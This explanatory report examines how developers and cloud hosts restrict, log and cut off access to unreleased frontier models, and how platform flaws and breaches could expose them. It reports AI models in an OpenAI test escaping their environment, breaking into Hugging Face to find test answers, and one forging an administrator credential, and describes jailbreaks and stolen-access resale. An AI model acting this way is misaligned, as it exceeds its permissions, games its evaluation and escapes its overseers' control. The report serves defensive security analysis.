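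Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarised Semafor's reporting differently. It reported that officials suspected the group of using a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had discovered. Albergotti traced the jailbreak to Fable 5, which was open to the public, so Fortune's version would describe misuse of a public model rather than access to a restricted one.

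WIRED gave a more specific explanation, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, had access to Mythos as a Glasswing partner. US officials were alarmed by what they saw as its ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access when the White House asked. SK Telecom's parent group has large business interests in China and held a stake in a Chinese state-owned phone company until 2009. James's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that SK Telecom denied any ties to China and said the anonymous claims "lack verified facts".

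In July the forecasting service FutureSearch estimated about a 20% chance that a China-linked entity had obtained meaningful access before the order. It had no doubt that SK Telecom had used the model, but doubted that the company counted as China-linked, and knew of no public evidence that anyone had passed the access on. The estimate is a judgement that secret intelligence could change. If WIRED's account is right, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whom to trust, so better passwords would have made no difference.

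The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations to the government for approval and later added 50 more. But a list of organisations gives little information about the individuals who will use the model at each one.

### How small risks add up

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought the April leak "was bound to happen". He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, and that every addition made a leak more likely. In June, Anthropic planned to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to a Reuters report cited by VPN Central.

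A simple calculation illustrates how the number of people with access affects the risk of a leak. Suppose 20 people at each organisation can use the model, for a total of 1,000 before the expansion and 4,000 after it, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of leaking access through carelessness, theft or intent. Nobody has measured these numbers.

Each person then has a 99.9% chance of getting through the month without a leak. If the leaks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each person, and the chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

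- 1,000 people: 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%
- 4,000 people: 1 − 0.999^4,000 ≈ 98%

To cut the monthly chance to 5% with 4,000 people, each person's risk would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 78,000. Training and reminders are unlikely to achieve that.

The independence assumption is wrong, however, because people at the same organisation share login systems, administrators and contractors, so their leaks tend to happen together. In the extreme case, all 20 people at an organisation leak at once or not at all. The chance of at least one leak is then only about 5% for 50 organisations and 18% for 200, but any leak exposes 20 people's access. These percentages are too low if the shared system adds a risk of its own, as an overly broad permission does.

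People also differ in how risky they are. Suppose ten of the 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of leaking and the rest have none. The average risk is still 0.1%, and the chance of a leak is about 65%, almost the same as before. But the developer could remove the risk by finding those ten people and revoking their access. A contractor's worker who spends time in a channel devoted to unreleased models might well be one of them.

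A leak in one month can also change the chance of another in the next. A publicised leak may frighten organisations into tightening their controls, or it may show other people how to get in.

Lindner went further, saying that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. The calculation gives some support to his view that a leak was likely, but it can't show who benefited. His suspicion is reasonable because China's intelligence services have far more resources than a group of enthusiasts, but the April case is not evidence that China gained access.

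### What an intruder gets

Someone with borrowed access can do most of what the account's owner can, which could be a great deal with Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that the model combined four browser flaws into an attack that escaped the protections of both the browser and the operating system, which would normally take experts months. The Discord group apparently used the model to build websites, but the only source for this is the group itself.

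Distillation, or training an imitation on a model's answers, requires many answers. If the Discord group had sent 300 requests a day for two weeks, it would have collected about 4,200, less than a thousandth of the 16 million interactions in Anthropic's complaint against the Chinese developers. A proxy service can collect answers more easily because it can keep every customer's prompts and answers, and it gets paid while doing so. Answers from a restricted model would presumably sell for more than those from a public model, because buyers could not get them elsewhere.

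None of these methods gives the intruder the weights, so shutting down the endpoint still ends the access. Anthropic did this in June for a different reason. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours of the government's order and restored them gradually after negotiations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Anyone using those models through a stolen account or a proxy would have lost access along with legitimate customers.

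## How developers limit and watch use before release

Suppose an engineer at an electricity company asks Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that Anthropic restricts, to look for flaws in the software that runs a power grid. The request must pass several checks before the engineer gets an answer, and someone may review it afterwards. Who runs each check depends on whether the host or the developer operates the model.

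| Check on a request to Claude | Host-operated (Bedrock, Google-managed) | Developer-operated (for example Microsoft Foundry) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the organisation | Developer | Developer |
| Login | Host | Host, for customers who come through a cloud account |
| Permission for the model | Host, once the developer has approved | Developer, alongside the customer's own cloud roles |
| Network limits | Host | Host or developer |
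| Misuse filters | Host, on Google together with the developer | Developer |
| Logs of prompts and answers | Host, which may or may not share them | Developer |
| Cutting off access | Either can decide, but the host has to act | Either |

The published rules cover customers of announced models with restricted access. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much less about how they admit testers to unannounced models. The customer rules also don't mention the contractors who evaluate models for Anthropic. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April reportedly gained access through one of these contractors.

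### Approving the organisation

About 150 organisations joined Project Glasswing's first 50 in June 2026. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which does not list the requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how carefully it chose them.

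Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals models that refuse fewer of their work requests. It has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
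| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, and the tier determines which requests the safeguards allow. Access is much broader than under Project Glasswing. An independent researcher with a paid Claude plan can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

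The engineer's company would probably get Defense Access, which Anthropic considers enough for most operators of critical infrastructure. The company would need Specialized Access to have the model attack the grid's control software in a test, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* assigned existing Glasswing members to this top tier without a new review for current models. If all 200 or so members filled every seat, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access Anthropic offers.

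Under the same version, Anthropic may turn an organisation down if someone might divert the model's abilities to other uses, if a government could compel access, or if the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

Much of the vetting relies on applicants' own statements. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it runs background checks, uses company-controlled devices and restricts what its network can send out. Anthropic's software can enforce other rules directly. In the Claude Console, a workspace (a separate area for one team's work) stays inactive until it meets the tier's login requirements. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

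OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited scheme for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red, which only organisations can request, adds models trained for hacking tasks. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business identity check by the verification company Persona, followed by OpenAI's internal review.

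In an internal OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with normal safeguards and 2% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95% (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). An attacker seeking this kind of help would therefore gain far more from stealing a Red account than a Blue one, which adds almost nothing to normal access.

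### Login, permission and network

After Anthropic approves a company, an administrator identifies the company's cloud account to Anthropic by running a command that proves control over it. Access to Mythos models on a third-party cloud begins about five business days after approval. From then on, Anthropic isn't involved in individual requests to a host-operated deployment. On Bedrock, Anthropic knows which account it approved but can't see which employee is using the model.

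Login methods vary in strength. The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use it. The Verification Program allows Defense Access customers to use keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. In the Claude Console, the two higher tiers already require customers to turn keys off. Microsoft likewise accepts only its own login service, Entra ID, for Mythos models.

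Anthropic instead recommends Workload Identity Federation, which it opened to all customers in June 2026. A customer's program presents a signed token from a system the customer already uses, such as its AWS or Google account. Anthropic checks the signature and the customer's rules, then issues a short-lived token limited to certain roles. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) adds that the audit log records every token exchange and request under the program's own identity, which a shared key would hide.

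Short lifetimes limit how much a thief can use a stolen credential. Suppose a thief steals a credential at a random moment in its lifetime and sends a steady 300 requests a day. A seven-day key would have 3.5 days left on average, enough for about 1,050 requests, while a one-hour token would have 30 minutes left, enough for about six. Sending requests faster would raise both totals. Anthropic's *Authentication* also warns that a long-lived secret used to obtain the tokens can undermine this protection, since someone who steals that secret can keep making new tokens.

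Tying credentials to a device would make copied credentials less useful. Anthropic offers something similar for iPhone and Mac apps. Apple's App Attest service confirms that a particular installation is genuine, and Anthropic then issues it a token that lasts an hour. This check happens when the app requests the token and apparently isn't repeated for each later request, so a thief could perhaps use a copied token on another device until it expires. Anthropic built this for apps that companies distribute to the public, and its rules for restricted models do not require it.

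OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity to the real website without giving a fake site anything it can reuse. OpenAI does not accept software passkeys instead. The key protects the login from remote thieves, but it doesn't tie later requests to one computer, and its owner can lend it to someone else.

Users who have logged in still need permission to use the specific model. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off even for approved organisations until an owner turns it on for particular projects or groups of users, and a key from any other project doesn't work. Google Cloud says it rejects requests for some models until the customer has enabled data sharing with the developer. Before the customer can do that, someone with authority to bind the company has to accept an "Advanced AI Safety Addendum". For Claude Fable 5, Google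 Cloud also asks customers about their company and how they intend to use the model.

Either the developer or the cloud provider may decide who can use a restricted model. Microsoft lets Anthropic alone decide who can use the Mythos models, but it sets the eligibility criteria for restricted models that it sells directly. Microsoft first offered GPT-6 Astra through a limited-access programme.

A network restriction checks where a request comes from. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes an option for Enterprise customers that checks the source address of every authenticated request against a list of approved addresses. OpenAI requires such a list by default for using GPT-6 Cyber through its API. In a host-operated deployment, the host has to do this check because the requests arrive at its endpoint.

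A list of approved network addresses prevents someone from using a stolen key at home, but a dishonest employee could still relay a reseller's requests through a computer inside the approved network. The outbound network controls that Anthropic requires for Red Team Access would make this harder, provided the customer has them in place.

### Filters, and who reads the logs

Misuse filters check users' requests and the model's answers. The access programmes loosen these filters to allow legitimate security work, but even approved users face some limits. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep blocking credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. But a filter often can't determine whose system a user is attacking, so as a developer loosens its filters, it has to rely more on knowing its users and reading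 the logs.

On Bedrock, Anthropic can't read customers' prompts and answers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched, AWS required this data to be shared with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, whereas data for every earlier Bedrock model had stayed within AWS's boundary. AWS has since reversed this rule. According to *Data retention*, AWS now keeps prompts and answers for the Fable models for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but shares none of the content with Anthropic. Customers who refuse this review can't use the models.

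Google also keeps every prompt and answer for up to 30 days for the models covered by its addendum, which include all versions of Mythos, Fable and GPT Astra. It requires customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to share this data with Anthropic. On Foundry, Anthropic processes the prompts and answers, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and usage data. An investigator there might therefore need Anthropic's records to see what someone asked and Microsoft's to identify them.

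Anthropic therefore sees much more activity on some clouds than on others. If a reseller split its requests between Google and Bedrock, Anthropic could find the requests on Google but would depend on AWS to notice the rest. AWS could warn Anthropic about a suspicious account without sharing the content. But Anthropic could not search the Bedrock logs for a pattern it had found elsewhere, or check what AWS's filters had missed.

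The Verification Program normally requires data retention, but on Bedrock it is currently open only to customers who are exempt from retention. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags. These customers get looser safeguards, and nobody keeps their prompts. They may well be among the most trustworthy customers, but if one of their accounts leaked, there would be little evidence to examine.

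AWS's and Anthropic's descriptions are also hard to reconcile. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS staff may review flagged traffic for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which sounds like the human review that Anthropic says is missing. One description may be out of date, or Anthropic may want a kind of review that AWS doesn't offer.

OpenAI has also accepted less visibility into how its models are used. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI might restrict its more permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose, but it now offers Daybreak on Bedrock. OpenAI approves each customer but can't watch what they do afterwards. AWS retains only flagged traffic from OpenAI's restricted models, for automated checks, and does not share it. Both Daybreak models that OpenAI lists for Bedrock are from the GPT-5.6 generation, so OpenAI may be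 keeping the stronger GPT-6 Cyber where it can monitor use more closely.

Developers can't simply insist on seeing everything, because prompts may contain a customer's secret code or unpatched flaws. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 in June while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cites Reuters and The Verge. Anthropic plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible customers will keep the data in cloud storage they control. This would help with confidentiality, but a dishonest administrator could delete evidence of misuse unless the storage prevents it.

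### Cutting off access

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw programme access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. On Bedrock, AWS would normally have to notice such activity first, and it may suspend customers who break the terms or don't answer its questions. Google's staff may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts before suspending the account. This is fair to honest customers, but it also alerts those misusing the model that their prompts have been flagged.

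Withdrawing access may not take effect at once. OpenAI tells customers to allow up to about 15 minutes for changes to project settings to apply. Anthropic warned in its October guidance that changes to an access level on Bedrock "can take some time to reach the account". That warning was about turning access on, but turning it off may be just as slow. In a leak, a developer would want the host to have a faster way to cut off access.

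The customer has to remove individual employees' access, since the developer may not know that someone has left. Anthropic's older API keys keep working after their creator leaves, but each newer key belongs to a person or a program and stops working when the customer removes that owner from the organisation.

### Tracing a leak to its source

One way to trace leaked access is to give each partner a different name for the same model. If a name then appears in a screenshot or a reseller's price list, the developer can see which partner it was assigned to. The host can also refuse any request that uses the name from another partner's account, and flag it as a possible leak. If Anthropic had done this with the red teamers who reportedly tested "claude-oceanus-v1-p", the posted identifier would have immediately narrowed the search for the source.

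OpenAI also uses separate model names, but assigns them by tier instead of by partner. On Bedrock, Daybreak Blue customers call "openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol" and Daybreak Red customers call "openai.gpt-5.6-cyber". If the Blue name appeared on a reseller's list, it would suggest that the seller had a Blue account, but not whose account it was. A seller could easily defeat separate names for each partner by renaming the model, and each extra name would have to be registered and kept out of public lists.

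Watermarking the model's answers would be harder to evade. While generating text, a model often has several good choices for the next token. At each step, the software can use a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves and nudge the model towards one of them. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured half.

If unmarked text contains 50% favoured tokens and marked text 60%, a marked passage of 400 tokens will contain 240 of them on average, compared with 200 in an unmarked passage. The standard deviation for unmarked text is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so 240 is four standard deviations above the average. An unmarked passage would reach that count by chance about once in 30,000 times. If each of 200 partners had its own key, the developer would test the passage against all 200, and the chance of at least one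 false match would rise to about 0.6%. A match would therefore be enough to start an investigation, but not to accuse anyone.

Watermarking works best on long prose. The mark is weaker in code because the model has fewer choices about what to write, and code is much of what people want from Mythos. A leaker can also have another model rewrite the text to try to remove the mark. In a host-operated deployment, the host would have to run the watermarking software and know which key belongs to which partner.

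Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to their access programmes do not mention marked answers or a separate name for each partner, so both measures should count as proposals. However, a developer that used secret marks would have good reason not to disclose them.

### How many people to let in

In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to verify many defenders with Anthropic's decision to limit access to about 40 organisations. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position. In June it predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos within six to 12 months. If that is right, restricting defenders' access for long gains little, because attackers will get similar abilities elsewhere.

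Evidence also suggests that access helps. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Many defenders outside such programmes have met high refusal rates, which often prevent them from doing this work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The argument against admitting more organisations is that each one adds to the risk of a leak. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them, so doubling the number of people searching won't double the number of fixes. The benefit of each addition probably also falls as the list grows, because Anthropic started with the organisations whose software matters most. The added risk probably doesn't fall, and smaller organisations may have weaker security. This favours something like the present tiers, in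 which many people use the model with strong safeguards and few use it without them, although a jailbreak could give the larger group capabilities meant only for the smaller one.

Independent safety testers have a better claim to early access than most defenders, because testers who get a model after launch can no longer influence whether or how the developer releases it. Defenders still benefit from a model that arrives a month late. Anthropic named safety testers among its priorities for later expansions of Glasswing. Since thousands of people already have access, a few dozen testers would add little risk, as long as each can access only one model, not a whole testing environment.

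## How flaws in a hosting platform can expose the models it stores

Approval, login and misuse filters apply to requests to a running model. An intruder who takes control of the hosting platform can bypass them, and may be able to copy the weights without sending the model a request.

### Who has to secure what

Cloud companies split security work with their customers, which they call shared responsibility. AWS, for example, handles security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, hardware and the software that keeps tenants apart. Its customers handle security "in" the cloud, which covers their own programs, logins and the permissions they grant.

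This division of responsibilities suits a developer that rents machines for training. In a host-operated deployment such as Bedrock, the host also takes over most of the developer's responsibilities.

| Task | Developer rents machines | Host runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding buildings and hardware | Host | Host |
| Keeping tenants apart | Host | Host |
| Updating the software that runs the model | Developer | Host |
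| Deciding which programs may read the weights | Developer, through the host's permission system | Host |
| Protecting the developer's own logins | Developer | Developer |
| Noticing an intruder | Both, each in its own logs | Host |

A customer can undo a host's security measures. In July 2026, AI models that had escaped from a test at OpenAI used a sandbox, an isolated area for running code, on the cloud platform Modal. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Modal customer had set up the sandbox so that anyone on the internet could run code in it. Modal's technology chief said that the platform itself "wasn't compromised", which is a fair defence under shared responsibility.

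Default settings are harder to assign. The host chooses them, the customer may change them, and many customers never look.

### Excessive permissions

Programs on a cloud have their own accounts, with permissions much like a person's. Anyone who takes over a program can do whatever its account can, so each account should have only the permissions its task requires. Hosts are tempted to grant more because a program without enough permissions will fail as soon as a customer uses it, whereas extra permissions cause no trouble until someone abuses them.

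Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two flaws in Google's Vertex AI (The Hacker News, November 2024). Palo Alto Networks has a reason to stress attacks that exploit such flaws because it sells protection against them, but Google accepted the findings and fixed both flaws.

The first flaw involved custom training jobs, in which customers run their own code on Google's machines. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* explains that the account running this code could read every storage bucket (a cloud folder) and the database tables in the customer's project, a workspace that groups related work. It could also create buckets and delete any of them. An employee with permission only to start training jobs could therefore have read all of this data.

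An attacker could exploit the second flaw only if someone at the victim company installed a model the attacker had tampered with. The researchers did this in a test project of their own, and the tampered model gave them control of the account that Google uses to run customers' models. They used it to copy every other model deployed in the project. They also copied the adapters of language models, which are the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model, even though Google had switched off the export button for these models.

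The researchers did not access another customer's models. For language models, the detailed evidence covers the adapters rather than the much larger base models they modify.

In a later study, *Double Agents*, Unit 42 researchers deployed a malicious AI agent on Vertex AI and extracted the credentials of the Google-managed account that the agent used. By default, this account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. If a company had stored a model's weights in the same project as an office assistant, anyone who took over the assistant could have read the weights. The account also gave the researchers access to private Google repositories, from which they downloaded software that runs the Vertex service.

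They could not open one restricted Google bucket whose address they had found. Google also confirmed that the account could not alter the software Google supplies to all customers, which would have been far more serious. Google changed the deployment process, revised its documentation to explain these accounts, and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has narrower permissions. That advice is sound, but customers who don't read the documentation may still be using the default account with all its permissions.

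### Broken isolation

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), published by Unit 42 on 16 June 2026, describes a flaw in the software development kit that customers install to work with Vertex AI. An outsider could have exploited it without any access to the victim's project. When a customer uploaded a model, the kit first put the files in a temporary storage bucket. If the customer had not chosen a bucket, the kit generated a name from the project's ID and region. It then checked that the bucket existed, but not who owned it, so an attacker who had already created a bucket with that name would receive the model.

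In their test, the researchers replaced the uploaded model with one containing hidden code before Google's systems collected it. When the customer deployed the model, the code ran on Google's side and sent the researchers credentials for the account that runs models. With these, they could read models from other deployments in the same Google-run area, including one complete model with its trained weights. They could also list the customer's database tables and read internal logs.

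Hadad concentrates on this replacement because it makes everything else possible. The upload alone would have been a disaster for the owner of a secret model, since the weights would already be in the attacker's storage.

The attack worked only if the default bucket did not already exist in the region, which is common for a new project, and the customer had not named another (The Hacker News, 2026). The researchers read only models in their own testing environment, and Hadad describes no attack on a real customer. They did not test the separate services through which Google offers Claude and its own Gemini models. Developers do not publish how they deliver weights to a host, so outsiders cannot tell whether they rely on a default bucket name.

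Google gave the report top priority within four days. It released a fix after 26 days that added random characters to the bucket's name, and another after 41 days that checks who owns the bucket. But the kit runs on customers' machines, so Google could not repair every copy itself. Hadad advises all customers to update.

The two studies suggest a deeper, longer-lasting problem. The account that the researchers captured in 2026 has the same name as the one they captured in 2024, "custom-online-prediction", and both times it could read models from other deployments. Either Google's earlier repair left that ability in place or a later change restored it. The two fixes of 2026 closed one way of capturing the account without changing what it could read. Google may have narrowed the account's permissions separately, but Hadad does not mention it.

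### Stolen credentials and the host's management systems

A host manages its cloud through systems that create accounts, issue login tokens and start machines. Credentials for these systems are much more useful to an attacker than one customer's password. The most useful are signing keys, which the host uses to mark login tokens as genuine. Anyone with a signing key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

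In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

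The intrusion depended on several mistakes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused an outage, and had not yet automated it. The key was for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's email service accept it for business and government accounts too, so the hackers could open almost any mailbox on the service. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that it paid extra for, and told Microsoft.

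The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It found that other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. It also left an incorrect public explanation in place for months.

The hackers were after email, and the board did not report any theft of AI models. But the same kind of failure would defeat several safeguards around restricted models. For instance, customers who use the Mythos models on Microsoft's cloud have to log in through Microsoft's own service, and short-lived tokens do little to stop someone who can forge new ones. Depending on which accounts the key worked for, the forger might be able to use a model or reach the storage that holds its weights.

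### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, a startup with more than 10,000 customers, runs mostly open-weight models for other companies. On 6 October 2026, it found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's two public statements about the incident. Fireworks first said that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that some customers stored with it, but that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, after hiring Unit 42 to investigate, it said the intruder had also reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and "incomplete model weights".

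The second breach came through a Fireworks supplier. On 23 October, an intruder attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day used that company to get into Fireworks' development machines. The breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customers' data, according to a person cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A customer that had checked only Fireworks would have missed the risk from its supplier.

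It is unclear whether anyone took a usable model. "Incomplete" could mean that the intruder got only some of a model's files, which might be useless without the rest. It could also mean that the model was still in training, and a copy made near the end of training can be almost as good as the finished model. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the bulletin, describes the weights as "unfinished", which favours the second reading, but Fireworks' English wording allows both. Because the original weights of open models are public, a thief might also need only the small part a customer had added.

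No complete model is known to have leaked, but this case comes close to a publicly confirmed theft of weights, which the *International AI Safety Report* had not found as of December 2025. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, but that assurance held for only about a month.

The intruders in the first breach apparently wanted access to models rather than their weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks connected the attacks to LLMjacking, the theft of access to language models for resale. Google's security researchers have seen such thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges at one company in a day. A group looking for access to sell may also come across weights and have to decide what to do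 with them.

Credentials stored at Fireworks seem to have led intruders further. Three customers attributed incidents of their own to the company, although, as David points out, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three:

- Uber said that someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving licence data in a cloud area it had built for the supplier. Uber's alerts did not fire.
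- The coding company Cursor said that a key it had given Fireworks opened a store of records from its coding agents. Unhidden credentials in those records led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours.
- Notion, which makes workplace software, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

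Fireworks replaced the affected credentials, removed excess permissions and moved some training work to a more isolated environment. By mid-November, it had not said how the intruder first obtained the credentials. Until it knows, it can't be sure that it has closed that route.

### How AI changes the odds

Skilled people have to read a lot to find flaws like those in Vertex AI. Hadad's team used a language model to search Google's code and reports that analysis that once took days is now much faster. Attackers can also use language models to speed up this work.

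The clearest demonstration so far happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI tested how well several models could hack, with their refusals turned down, in an environment that had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with program packages. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They also used accounts on four other services, and used a sandbox on Modal as a base for the attack.

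Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its site, but on 16 July it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

The models also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate run on the same day, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and created a new administrator credential for itself. This resembles what the hackers did to Microsoft in 2023, except that nobody had told the model to attack OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI later concluded the behaviour had first appeared in its research environment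 more than two months before the breach.

One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Security plans for unreleased models usually focus on protecting the model, but a host that runs one during testing may also need protection from it. OpenAI did not report in its July statement that the models copied any weights. Afterwards, the company deactivated and encrypted the prototype and withdrew researchers' access to it.

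The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested whether newer OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network, which AISI describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones, and its builders had not planted a way in. Both models took it over without human help in every completed run, 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that got into Hugging Face, never succeeded.

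The test conditions favoured the attacking models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. A large cloud has security staff working around the clock and many more layers of defence, so the test does not show that either model could break into one.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run still cost only $168, while RAND's definition of an amateur attacker allows for $1,000. AISI did not rate its network on RAND's scale, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that RAND's budgets now buy far more than they did in 2024. An attacker would need a capable model without working safeguards, such as an open-weight model or a stolen copy of an unreleased one. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by six to 10 months, and the gap was smaller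 in its later tests. A stolen model could help the attacker steal the next one.

Defenders can use language models too. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion with the help of one that sorts its security alerts, and used others to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the logs, which were full of attack commands, so it had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. A small host might lack the machines or staff to do that during an attack.

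### Large hosts and concentrated targets

The main argument for a large host is that it has more people to find and fix flaws, and can fix them quickly. Google has a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, staff to judge the reports, and engineers who can repair a central system for every customer at once. Few developers could match that in their own data centres, especially while also training models. Fast repair matters more as AI finds flaws faster.

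Even large cloud providers can have serious security failures. In 2023, one stolen Microsoft key exposed customers around the world, and a customer noticed the breach before Microsoft did. Breaking into a host that stores several developers' models could also give an attacker access to more than one of them, so a state might reasonably spend much more on attacking it.

Suppose four developers each store an unreleased model, and any host has a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes everything it holds. These numbers are invented for illustration.

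- On one shared host, there is a 2% chance that all four models leak.
- On four separate hosts, with independent breaches, the chance that at least one model leaks is 1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%, but the chance that all four do is close to zero.

If a single stolen model could do most of the harm, the shared host is the safer choice, even though a breach there would be worse. That advantage disappears if storing many models together attracts enough attacks to push the shared host's yearly breach risk above 7.8%. The calculation assumes that small hosts are as secure as large ones, which favors the small ones.

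Developers share large hosts and also place their models on several of them. Anthropic's models, for example, are on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, each of which also serves other developers. Anthropic therefore takes on both the risk of concentration at large hosts and the risk of extra copies. If each host independently has a 2% chance of leaking a given model in a year, the chance that at least one of the three does is about 5.9%. The wide choice of hosts benefits customers after launch but hardly anyone before it.

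A large host is probably still the better place for an unreleased model, because its staff and its ability to patch flaws are hard to replace. Keeping the model on one such host for as long as possible, and placing the other copies shortly before launch, is a more useful precaution than avoiding large hosts. Like registering a model's name late, this leaves less time for testing.

### What a security audit establishes

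Customers can rarely inspect a host themselves, so they ask for an auditor's report. The most common kind in the United States is SOC 2, which follows standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The host describes a system and the controls that protect it, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave, and an independent accounting firm then gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to 12 months, and lists the exceptions the auditors found.

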